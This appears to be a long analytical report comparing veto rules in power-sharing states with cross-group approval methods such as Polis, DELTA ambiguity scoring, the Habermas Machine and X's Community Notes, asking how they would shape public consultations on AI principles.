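Northern Ireland also had two one-day suspensions in 2001, which gave the parties more time to negotiate. The breaks between 2000 and 2007 were formal suspensions by the British government, while the later two began when a party withdrew. The four long breaks together took up about ten of the 24 years after power-sharing began in December 1999.

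The petition of concern did not cause these collapses. Northern Ireland's first minister and deputy first minister hold office jointly, so if one resigns, the other loses the post too. The parties entitled to fill the posts can then block a new executive by refusing to nominate anyone. McCulloch and McEvoy describe in *‘Bumps in the Road Ahead’* how Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness resigned on 9 January 2017 over the first minister's alleged role in a failed renewable heating scheme. The dispute soon grew to include the Irish language, same-sex marriage and Brexit. The British and Irish governments convened four rounds of talks over the following year, and all failed.

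The collapse also led to same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland, which the DUP had vetoed. In 2019, with no executive in Belfast, the parliament in London legislated for it and decriminalized abortion there, which the DUP also opposed. A group can keep the existing law in place by blocking a proposal, but if it brings down the government, someone else may make the decision.

In Belgium, the new government took 541 days to form after the 2010 election, mainly because Dutch- and French-speaking parties disagreed about how much power to give the regions. The parties were deciding whether to govern together, which no rule obliged them to do. The deal that ended the deadlock led to a major constitutional reform that transferred many more powers to the regions. Neither a count of days nor a count of laws would describe this combination of long delay and major reform well.

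Lebanon reserves the presidency for a Maronite Christian by convention, and parliament elects the president. By established practice, two thirds of its members must attend, so just over a third can block an election by staying away. Finding a candidate acceptable to several communities is also difficult. During the second vacancy, the Shia movement Hezbollah backed Suleiman Frangieh, whom the largest Christian party opposed.

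### Horowitz's criticism and the replies

The political scientist Donald Horowitz argues that power-sharing tends to end in immobilism. A minority demands a veto as a condition of joining the government, and the veto then prevents the government from acting. It also prevents reform of the system, because the groups that benefit from the guarantees can block any change to them. Horowitz prefers electoral rules that make politicians seek votes from other communities, so that moderates have an advantage before they take office. McCulloch and McEvoy note that he also sees foreign governments as an obstacle to reform, because those that persuaded the parties to accept an agreement have an interest in keeping it.

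Lijphart accepts that power-sharing can be slow, but he denies that fast decisions are necessarily better. He argues that in a deeply divided society, majority rule may be more decisive at first but less effective later, because a community that is always in opposition has little reason to accept the government's decisions.

John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who defend power-sharing, particularly in Northern Ireland, ask what the realistic alternative was. Northern Ireland had majority rule from 1921 to 1972, and unionists governed alone throughout. More than 3,500 people died in the conflict that began in the late 1960s. An executive that collapses every few years looks worse than Denmark's government, but much better than a return to that violence. McGarry and O'Leary concede that agreements brokered by outsiders are often less secure than those the parties reach themselves, but they think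 outsiders can be useful in running them.

McCulloch and McEvoy cite a count of 103 civil wars between 1945 and 2009, of which 59 recurred in some form. The count doesn't show whether power-sharing makes peace last longer. An Irish official told them that each crisis in Northern Ireland had settled some issues permanently, although officials who run such talks have a reason to think so.

McGarry and O'Leary's reply is also a better defense of sharing power than of any particular veto. Even if the alternative to a joint executive was violence, it doesn't follow that any 30 members of the Assembly needed the power to block a proposal on any subject. Horowitz could be right about the drawbacks of broad vetoes even if McGarry and O'Leary are right that both communities had to be in government.

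### Why the countries are hard to compare

Divided societies adopt group vetoes partly because they are already hard to govern, so a comparison of Bosnia with Denmark would mix the effects of vetoes with the effects of division. Suppose ten deeply divided countries would pass 40 percent of their bills under any voting rule, and ten others would pass 80 percent. If only the divided countries adopted vetoes, countries with vetoes would pass bills at half the rate of the others, even though the vetoes had no effect.

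Selection can also make grand coalitions look better at passing reforms than they are. Parties sometimes form them because of an economic crisis, and governments tend to pass more reforms in a recession. The coalition may get credit for changes that the crisis would have forced on any government. Angelova and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time and accounting for recessions. But parties in wide and narrow coalitions may still differ in ways that the data do not capture.

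A rule change within one political system provides stronger evidence. For about two decades, the member states of the European Community normally made important decisions by unanimity, which gave every government a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, allowed a qualified majority to decide many matters concerning the single market. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and the member states completed the single market within five years. But the governments changed the rule because they already wanted a single market, so the new rule does not fully explain this progress.

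### How far the comparison applies to AI specifications

Much of the deadlock in these countries results from party strategy. Opposition parties sometimes reject a policy they prefer to the status quo because the government would get the credit. Leaders threaten to resign, or delay a deal in the hope of gaining seats at the next election. Opinion groups in a Polis consultation have no leaders, do not bargain and can't bring down a government by leaving, and their members usually vote once. In Lebanon, members of parliament can block a decision by staying away, but people who stay away from Polis drop out of the data, and their group may lose its veto. Opinion groups would be more like parties if a developer consulted the public every year and churches, unions or campaign groups told their members how to vote.

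But opinion groups have no leaders to negotiate a package, as the German parties did with taxes, or to write a joint program before voting begins. An online consultation could therefore have less deliberate obstruction than a parliament but still reject more proposals that both sides would have accepted as part of a package.

If a consultation passes no principles, the developer is still in charge of the model and can keep its existing text or write a new one alone. The closest parallel is Northern Ireland in 2019, when London made decisions that the parties in Belfast had not made. An opinion group that blocks everything may therefore give the developer more power.

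The main defense of vetoes in divided states, that they prevent violence, is also weaker here because few people would take up arms over a chatbot's principles. A developer would have to justify a veto's drawbacks on other grounds, such as fairness to smaller groups or wider public trust in the result.

The narrowing of acceptable proposals applies much more directly, because it requires no strategy. Suppose three opinion groups of equal size vote as blocs, and each approves 70 out of 100 proposed principles. If the groups approve the same 70, a veto blocks nothing that a majority wants. But if each group rejects a different 30, with no overlap, only 10 principles have the approval of all three. The other 90 fail even though two thirds of the participants support each one. As in minimal winning cabinets, how much a unanimity requirement blocks depends on how far apart the groups are.

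This narrowing protects the default less reliably than it protects existing law in a parliament, because participants may not know how the model behaves now. The 10 principles that survive could still change that behavior a great deal. The evidence from states therefore gives good reason to expect fewer principles under a veto, but weaker reason to expect those principles to stay close to the default. A developer also cannot use the drop from 21 reforms a year to 14 to estimate the size of the effect, because that drop depends on party government and on what the coders counted as a reform.

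## Whether vague wording wins approval across groups

A group veto would block fewer principles if drafters could find wording that every group accepts. Vague wording might work, since each group could read its own preference into a phrase like "appropriate caution". If that happens often, veto rules probably do make specifications blander.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on cases

People can settle part of a question and leave the rest open, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds. In the first, people agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law", while disagreeing about larger questions. Sunstein considers such agreements crucial to making a constitution. In the second, people agree on a particular doctrine or practice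 without sharing a theory that would justify it.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result and on a narrow reason for it, and that when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Suppose one opinion group wants a model to keep users' medical details private because it regards privacy as a right, and another wants the same rule because it fears that patients will otherwise stop confiding in their doctors. The groups might argue at length about "respect personal autonomy" but quickly approve the specific rule.

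Vague wording should therefore win more approval when groups share an ideal but disagree about how to apply it, while precise wording should win more when they agree about the cases but not about the ideal. We can't determine from theory alone which situation is more common in a public vote.

Constitution drafters face the same choice between settling a question and leaving it open. In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) weigh Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, against error costs, which arise when a decision turns out worse than the drafters expected. A supermajority rule tends to reduce errors but makes agreement harder, so it gives drafters more reason to leave questions for later.

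The best argument for vague wording is that it limits the harm when drafters guess wrong about the future. In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the president's power because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It then won the presidency in 2000, and the limits it had asked for constrained it. Similarly, a value specification's precise rule for a chatbot that only answers questions may be a poor rule for a later version that sends emails and spends money, whereas "don't act beyond what the user has authorized" would cover both.

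This flexibility has a drawback, because someone has to decide what the vague words mean. Dong and colleagues point out that vague laws can leave citizens unsure what to obey and let officials enforce the rules selectively. American courts can strike down a criminal statute for this reason. When a value specification is vague, the developer and the AI system that rates the model's answers decide what it means.

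Ginsburg and Dixon prefer to postpone decisions more openly, through a "by law" clause that names a subject in the constitution and leaves the decision to a future legislature. In Kenya, opponents and supporters of abortion rights agreed that there should be rules on abortion but profoundly disagreed about what they should be. Of 981 national constitutions, 59 percent left at least one of 120 subjects to ordinary law in this way. A "by law" clause makes clear that a question is open and who should answer it, whereas a vague clause may be a deliberate compromise or an oversight, and people can disagree about whether courts or legislators should resolve it.

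Ginsburg and Dixon found that each additional "by law" clause was associated with about a 5 percent lower risk of a constitution being replaced, while vagueness had no significant relationship with a constitution's lifespan. They measured vagueness by how few words a constitution uses on each subject, which is crude because a long clause can be vague too. The lower risk may also partly reflect that countries whose factions trust a future legislature are more stable to begin with.

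Constitutions that took effect through a referendum contained more "by law" clauses, as we would expect if the need for wide approval encourages postponement, but the pattern did not appear when democracies were analyzed alone. For an AI model, the equivalent of a "by law" clause would be a principle that a named medical panel will set the rules on drug doses within six months. Groups that disagree about doses might all approve this principle, and it would be clear to everyone that it does not itself set any doses.

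### Unanimity and discretion in European law

The European Union's Council of Ministers, in which national governments vote on European laws, adopts some laws by unanimity and others by qualified majority, so the two rules can be compared within one institution. Franchino (2004), in *Delegating Powers in the European Community*, studied 158 major acts and found that the Council gave national authorities more power over policy when it acted unanimously, and relied more on the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it used a qualified majority.

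Later work reaches similar conclusions. In *The Powers of the Union*, Franchino uses five decades of data to argue that when ministers disagree about policy, some of them want to restrict what national administrations can do, and that majority voting makes this easier. *Where does implementation lie* (2020), which looks at laws passed since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, reports that the Commission has more discretion relative to national authorities when qualified majority voting applies.

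These results fit the idea that a veto encourages people to agree on a text while keeping their own policies. A government that doubts the value of a law can accept it more easily if its own officials will decide how to carry it out. But a law can grant discretion without being vague, for example by stating clearly that each country may set its own speed limit. The studies also measure who receives the discretion, so they do not show that unanimous laws leave more of it in total.

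Subject matter may explain part of the difference. The treaties have tended to keep unanimity for sensitive matters such as taxation, which governments would probably want to control under any voting rule. Franchino also found that the Council gave national authorities more power in technical fields, so the voting rule was only one influence.

The comparison between EU law and AI is weakest at implementation. Each EU government can carry out a loosely drafted law in its own way, so all of them can get roughly what they wanted. An AI developer usually trains one model for everyone, so if three groups approve "appropriate caution" with three different settings in mind, the model's default can match only one of them.

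### How DELTA measures ambiguity

To find out whether vague principles attract broader support, researchers need a way to measure vagueness. Dong and colleagues define ambiguity as disagreement about how a text applies to concrete cases, and they propose a score called DELTA to measure it. Several raters consider the same text and cases. For each case, they answer whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.

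judgment = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2

A rater who thinks the text permits the case scores 1, and one who thinks the text prohibits it scores 0. Someone who answers no to both questions, perhaps because the text has nothing to do with the case, scores 0.5. If m is the average judgment of all the raters, then

disagreement on a case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

The DELTA score is the average disagreement over all cases. It runs from 0, when the raters' verdicts always agree, to 1, when their verdicts split evenly on every case.

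Take an invented principle, "The model should be careful about medicines", with four raters and four cases.

| What the model does | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| States the normal dose of a painkiller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains when doctors exceed that dose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suggests a herbal tea for poor sleep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
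| Writes a poem about a hospital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The principle's DELTA score is (0 + 1 + 0.75 + 1) / 4, or about 0.69.

The score combines two sources of ambiguity. Raters hold firm but contradictory opinions on the higher dose, while on the poem they all give the same answer but each is undecided. DELTA treats both cases as maximally ambiguous. Dropping the poem lowers the score to 0.58, even though the principle's wording is unchanged. Scores are therefore comparable only between texts that the same raters judged against the same cases.

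Human raters would need a lot of time to judge hundreds of statements against dozens of cases, so Dong and colleagues mostly simulate them. GPT-5 writes the cases by inventing situations that comply with one statement and violate another on the same topic. It also invents about 30 stakeholders with opposing interests. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers the questions as each stakeholder would.

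To check the simulation against real people, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech. Some were precise, such as a ban on physical violence that explicitly exempts mere expression. Others were closer to slogans, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases came from 20 real controversies, including one over an instructor's social media post about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Thirty American adults judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The researchers asked them to apply the policy like a referee and ignore their own opinion of it.

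The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the policies and 0 unrelated ones. Dong and colleagues call this moderate, and it is based on only 20 policies in one field. The simulation still did better than directly asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was or using a dictionary that rates how concrete individual words are.

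Another test, set in Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, shows why a text's tone is a poor guide to its ambiguity. The researchers wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that two invented camps would apply identically, and ten that sounded concrete but depended on a term the camps understood differently. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while language models that rated the texts directly produced nearly the reverse ranking. The researchers designed the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they do not claim that DELTA would do well on a test designed to expose its own weaknesses.

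### Ambiguity and support on Polis

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to win broader support, and tested this on four Polis conversations, each with two opinion groups. One, from 2015, was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The other three came from Austria's 2022 national citizens' assembly on climate policy and covered energy, housing, and production and consumption. The researchers kept the 413 statements on which at least a fifth of each group had voted or passed, and compared each statement's DELTA score with its approval rate in the less favorable group.

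In the main analysis, none of the four conversations showed a significant relationship between a statement's ambiguity and its approval across groups. When the researchers repeated the analysis with stricter and looser minimums for how many people had responded, ambiguous statements still had no stable advantage. They had a slight disadvantage in the energy conversation, where the rank correlation was negative at every cut-off. It was between −0.14 and −0.30 at the cut-offs where it was statistically significant, including the one that required responses from a fifth of people.

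One explanation is that people distrust a proposal when they can't tell what it would do. A homeowner who fears a ban on gas boilers and a campaigner who wants one might both reject "make heating more responsible" because each suspects the other side will get to interpret it. A specific subsidy for insulation could please both. On this view, a statement wins over two groups by offering something both want, and vague wording makes that offer less credible.

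The absence of a relationship is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the simulated scores are noisy. Suppose support had a true correlation of 0.30 with ambiguity as judged by human raters. If the simulated scores correlate with human judgments at 0.48, and their errors are unrelated to support, the measured correlation would be only about 0.14. Even in the largest conversation, which had 133 statements, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.17 in either direction, so each test could miss a real advantage of this size. It is less likely that all four tests would miss it and that one would show a clearly negative correlation, so a large advantage for ambiguous wording is improbable in these conversations.

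The data are also correlational. A vague statement may lose votes because it is badly written or extreme, and a precise version might have done no better. The researchers did not adjust for the length or tone of statements. GPT-5 had translated all of them from Chinese or German, which could have removed some ambiguities and added others. An experiment that gave people a vague and a precise version of the same proposal would avoid most of these problems.

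None of the statements were about AI, and nobody has checked the simulated scores for these conversations against human raters. People know roughly what a carbon price or a taxi license is, and may notice when a proposal leaves out the details. They have less experience with how a principle changes a model's answers, so vague AI principles could win approval more easily than vague policy proposals. Researchers could test this on the broad principles that Americans approved in the 2023 experiment.

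### The Habermas Machine

Polis statements come from individuals who may not care whether the other side agrees. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, writes statements to find common ground. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system drafts four statements that the whole group might endorse, and the members rate and rank them. They criticize the winning draft, the system writes four revised versions, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes.

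Dong and colleagues used data from a 2023 trial with a representative sample of the British public. They measured the ambiguity of the winning statements on eight questions, including asylum, childcare and rejoining the European Union. They then kept only discussions that began with at least one supporter and one opponent, since a group that already agrees has no differences to resolve. This left 203 discussions and 1,706 ratings on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

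More ambiguous statements received markedly fewer "strongly agree" ratings. The combined share of people who slightly agreed or were neutral rose by about the same amount, while the share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents.

How much this would matter under a group veto depends on the ballot. On Polis, "strongly agree" and "slightly agree" would both count as agree votes, so a principle could keep its group-aware consensus score even if all its strong supporters became mild ones. But a person who became neutral would probably pass, so ambiguity could lower the score even if it led no one to disagree.

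Another explanation for the pattern is that bitterly divided groups may lead the system to write ambiguous statements and may also be lukewarm about anything it writes. A precise statement might have lost the opponents altogether. In that case, ambiguity would have kept them from disagreeing, even though the share who disagreed looks much the same. The analysis also includes only winning statements, so it can't show how often a group preferred a vague draft to a precise one. The full data contain the losing drafts, and comparing drafts within each group would better test what ambiguity does.

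### Common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

People who run such processes often have a different impression. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that people on different sides usually agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. They warn that methods based only on agreement may therefore favor statements too bland to serve as the basis of, say, a peace agreement. They base this on practical experience and did not measure it.

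Their study ran between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilding organizations. It treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three separate sides. Each side first held its own online dialogue on Remesh, partly to build trust. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

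In each dialogue, participants answered questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. The researchers selected answers with high approval in every group, using the minimum rule and the method behind Community Notes. A GPT-4 model condensed these into a short list of statements, local experts checked the wording, and everyone voted on the result. The table shortens the joint statements and gives each one's approval rate in the group that approved of it least.

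| Joint statement | Addressed to | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---:|
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | World leaders | 94% |
| Create an international fund for a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
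| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | Residents | 92% |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |

The list only partly supports the researchers' impression. The least approved statement makes a fairly specific and divisive demand, and the most approved one leaves open what self-determination would involve. But the demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages is very concrete, and it won slightly more approval than the call to recognize trauma. Approval of the five demands to world leaders ranged only from 90 to 94 percent, but the demands differed greatly in importance when participants ranked them. On a scale where 1 means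 that everybody put a demand first, the ceasefire and hostage release scored 0.88, and no other demand scored above 0.33.

These ten statements can't show whether vague wording wins approval across groups, because all of them had already passed through the same selection. If specific proposals tend to fail, most would have disappeared before the final vote. None of the ten proposes a border or a government for Gaza. The participants had also chosen to work for peace, and the researchers stress that the participants' views do not represent either population. Still, selecting for agreement on every side produced some statements that were not platitudes, even during a war.

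One episode suggests that precise wording can help win approval across groups. One of the "red lines" Israeli Jews set for the other side was justifying the attack of October 7, 2023. In a meeting of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders, people worried that this would stop anyone from discussing why the attack happened. They distinguished justifying the attack, which means claiming it was morally right, from explaining it, which means analyzing its causes. Only justification was off limits, and this narrower reading removed the objection.

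### How a platitude can count as clear

Three researchers who made the observation about anodyne statements also worked on DELTA. The two conclusions are compatible because DELTA measures whether readers apply a text in the same way, not how much the text rules out. If everyone thinks "care about the future" is consistent with every climate policy on the list, every judgment is 1, disagreement is 0, and the platitude gets the best possible clarity score.

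DELTA may rate some empty statements as clearer than some exact ones because of the questions used in the Polis analysis. Simulated raters were asked whether the intention behind a policy proposal supported or was compatible with a statement, and whether it contradicted the statement. Few proposals contradict a sufficiently bland statement, so it can score well. A precise statement can score poorly if many of the cases are about something else and raters answer no to both questions, as with the poem about a hospital.

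Suppose a conversation contains ten platitudes, ten precise proposals, and ten ambiguous proposals that readers interpret in conflicting ways. In each group, 90 percent approve the platitudes, 50 percent approve the precise proposals, and 70 percent approve the ambiguous ones. The platitudes and precise proposals both have low DELTA scores, and together they average 70 percent approval, the same as the ambiguous proposals. A researcher would find no relationship between ambiguity and approval, even though approval is 40 points higher for platitudes than for precise proposals.

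The wording hypothesis therefore has to distinguish ambiguous principles from empty ones. Groups approve an ambiguous principle with conflicting expectations, so some of them will be disappointed and the dispute is only delayed. An empty principle avoids this problem but requires no change, so a specification full of empty principles would tend to leave the model as it was. If platitudes do pass a veto more easily, that supports the default hypothesis more than the claim that a veto makes specifications ambiguous.

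The existing evidence mildly weakens that claim about ambiguity but provides little information about emptiness, which none of these studies measured. Konya and colleagues call for automated scores of how concrete or anodyne a statement is. Researchers could use such a score to repeat the Polis analysis, measuring emptiness instead of ambiguity.

### What people write when they need support

All of this evidence concerns texts that already exist. Drafters may still write vaguely because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it wins votes. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 university students in the United States to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favor domestic job applicants. An AI system used recorded interviews with 90 people to predict how much each of them would support a policy. Students could revise their text and see the new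 prediction, and those who won the most support received a $50 bonus.

One group of students could click on each interviewee and hear a recording of that person's experiences and reasons, while the control group saw only how support was distributed. In later interviews, some students from the control group described deliberately obscuring what their policies meant. One had added words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself", and tried to "convolute" the policy instead of considering other points of view. Students who could hear the recordings more often described changing the policy to meet a particular person's concern.

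Both groups raised predicted support from around 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. Those who had heard the recordings wrote policies that acknowledged opposing views more often, but this did not make the policies more popular. Their policies were not significantly more specific either, averaging 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 1.57 in the control group. The students who spoke of masking their meaning may have been unusual, or the extra words may have obscured a policy without removing the figures and conditions used to score specificity.

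The topic affected how specific the policies were much more than the recordings did. In both groups, policies on the minimum wage were far more specific than those on hiring, probably because a wage is a number and the students knew more about that topic. This confirms the need to compare wording within a single subject.

Polis participants are in much the same position as the control group, because votes against a statement come without reasons. If drafters obscure their meaning when they don't know why people object, letting each group explain its objections might improve clarity more than changing the formula would. However, the experiment did not test a veto. Every student was trying to raise total support, as predicted by an AI system, and nobody had to satisfy each faction separately.

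## Which subjects fail to win approval across groups

A clearly worded principle can still fail because its subject divides people. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, which has selected text by cross-group approval since 2022. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. If such a rule tends to block text on contested subjects, X should publish a smaller share of the notes on those subjects than of the notes on other subjects.

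### How the model scores a note

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the basic model behind X's scores. It converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

predicted rating = baseline + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The baseline is the same for everyone. The rater intercept measures generosity, so someone who calls almost every note helpful has a high one. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note, whatever their viewpoint. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoint as positions on a line with 0 in the middle. If the two factors are on the same side of 0, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating, while factors on opposite sides lower it.

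The model receives no labels for who is on the left or the right. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, which places people who rate the same notes alike near each other on the line. A penalty on large numbers keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty is five times as strong for intercepts as for factors, so when shared viewpoint could explain a note's good ratings, the model tends to attribute them to that rather than to general appeal.

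Whether a note is published depends mainly on its intercept. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Notes in between stayed unresolved and hidden. The current system adds other checks, including a limit on how far a note's factor can be from 0.

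Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and they belong to two camps with factors of 0.8 and −0.8. Without the penalty, three invented notes would score as follows.

| Note | Average rating, first camp | Average rating, second camp | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | Published |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Unresolved |
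| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 | Published |

If 90 of every 100 raters belong to the first camp, note B averages 0.92 and note A only 0.80, so an ordinary vote would favor B. The intercept is higher for A because it weights the two camps equally, whatever their size. But the intercept is closer to a balanced average than to a strict veto. Note C passes with lukewarm ratings from the second camp, whereas group-aware consensus (GAC) would give a principle with 100 and 50 percent approval a score of 0.50.

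Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who introduced the model in *Birdwatch*, used a continuous line to avoid sorting people into clusters. Unlike GAC scores, the model's scores therefore don't depend on where someone draws the boundaries between groups.

### Publication rates by subject

Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people had given 2.33 million notes by June 2026. They used keywords to identify notes on ten subjects. The middle column of the table shows the average distance of each subject's notes from the center of the main line of disagreement, which they interpret as left versus right.

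| Subject | Average distance from the center | Share of notes published |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.25 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 0.43 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

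X published 10.85 percent of notes across all subjects. The subjects that most divide left and right tend to have the lowest publication rates, with exceptions. Notes on guns were published slightly more often than average despite a wide left-right divide, and notes on Israel and Gaza had the lowest rate although they divided left and right less than notes on immigration did.

The keywords matched only 21 percent of notes, mostly in English. The comparison is also partly circular, because the same ratings determine both how divisive a note looks and whether X publishes it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, provide more independent evidence. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they followed. In all 13 countries studied, the line of disagreement that the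 model derived from ratings alone matched the main political divide.

In each of four elections, X published a smaller share of notes about the election than of all notes from the same weeks. The gap was largest in the 2024 US presidential election, at 6.9 percent of election notes and 14.7 percent of all notes. It was smaller in the United Kingdom (8.2 and 10.9 percent), France (12.8 and 16.8) and Germany (8.6 and 11.9). Among American notes from the full period to March 2025, X published 39 percent of those about scams, 6.0 percent of those about US politics and 5.5 percent of those about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

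Contributors rarely agree that an unpublished note is unhelpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12 percent of proposed notes were published and 3 percent were judged unhelpful by people with differing views. The other 85 percent never got a clear verdict. On a contested subject, the post therefore usually stays up without a note, which is the default outcome.

Some of the difference between subjects may come from the model. Politics accounts for about 65 percent of the posts with notes and 77 percent of the ratings, so the model mostly measures political disagreement. People with opposing politics may support the same soccer team, and if they approve a note that rival fans would reject, the model counts this as agreement across a divide. Nonpolitical subjects may therefore appear to have more consensus than they do, and a Polis conversation dominated by one dispute could produce the same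 error.

### A second line of disagreement

Two people with the same politics can still disagree about whether to believe a health agency or a major newspaper. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the model needed a second axis to represent such disagreements. They hid some ratings and predicted them with different versions of the model. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second axis added information but the third added almost none.

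They also estimated people's positions without notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how people rated notes on these two subjects. Adding a second dimension improved the predictions considerably, so that dimension seems to reflect a lasting difference between people rather than just marking certain subjects.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes on Ukraine and COVID have the most extreme positions on it. But they did not measure trust directly, and part of the axis may reflect region or language. They also could not confirm that the dimension in the COVID and Ukraine test was this same axis.

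To see how this disagreement affects publication, they started with notes that had at least 100 ratings, selected the fifth that divided left and right least, and sorted these by distance from the center of the second axis. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes nearest the center and 11.7 percent of those furthest away. The minimum matters because notes that are divisive on the second axis get fewer ratings, and notes with few ratings are rarely published. Without it, the rates were 45.8 and 2.7 percent.

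Adding a second axis to the model would not get these notes published under the current rule. Their intercepts are low in both versions, and some of them may be less helpful. With only one axis, X's model misses that people at one end of the second axis like these notes, and treats them as mildly unpopular with everyone. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish more of them. Requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it on either would be looser.

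Opinion groups can hide a disagreement in the same way. Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 percent of people distrust official medical advice and reject a principle that the model should follow it. Approval is 70 percent in both groups, so the groups appear to agree, but the principle's GAC is only 0.49. People who distrust institutions would have blocked the principle without forming a group of their own, and the organizers might never learn what the dispute was about.

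### Contested subjects or worse notes

People may write worse notes about elections, so a low publication rate for those notes does not by itself show that the rule filters out the subject. Note writers tend to write for their own side. An angry supporter of one party may submit an opinion, whereas a note about a scam would link to a police warning.

Note quality would have to differ greatly between subjects to explain the whole gap. If X published the same share of good notes on every subject and never published bad ones, the share of notes that are good would have to be almost four times as high for scams as for elections. Even if every scam note were good, only about 27 percent of election notes could be good.

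*Community Notes* (2025), by Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 percent of accurate notes on election misinformation never won enough agreement to be published. The 26 percent that did is more than double the 12 percent that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for proposed notes in general. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that accurate election notes do well, but it suggests that the system favors accuracy even on a divisive subject. We would need a figure for accurate notes about scams to tell how much the subject itself reduces an accurate note's chances.

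Some posts have no published note because nobody proposed one. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined before the 2026 midterm elections had no published note. This figure includes both claims whose notes failed to win approval and claims that nobody wrote a note about. Missing proposals are common on X, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed notes for only an eighth of the posts on which users requested one.

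Some notes on contested subjects still win approval. Meta based its version of Community Notes on X's algorithm, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found notes on politicians' posts during the midterm campaign. As the title indicates, some of these notes did not check a fact, so a count of published notes can overstate how much was corrected.

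X once used something close to majority rule. Until the end of February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84 percent of its raters approved, whatever their politics. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the change, and found that a smaller share of notes received a verdict under the new rule. Ten independent evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. The average score was 15.5 before the change and 28.8 after it, but with so few notes the difference could be due to chance.

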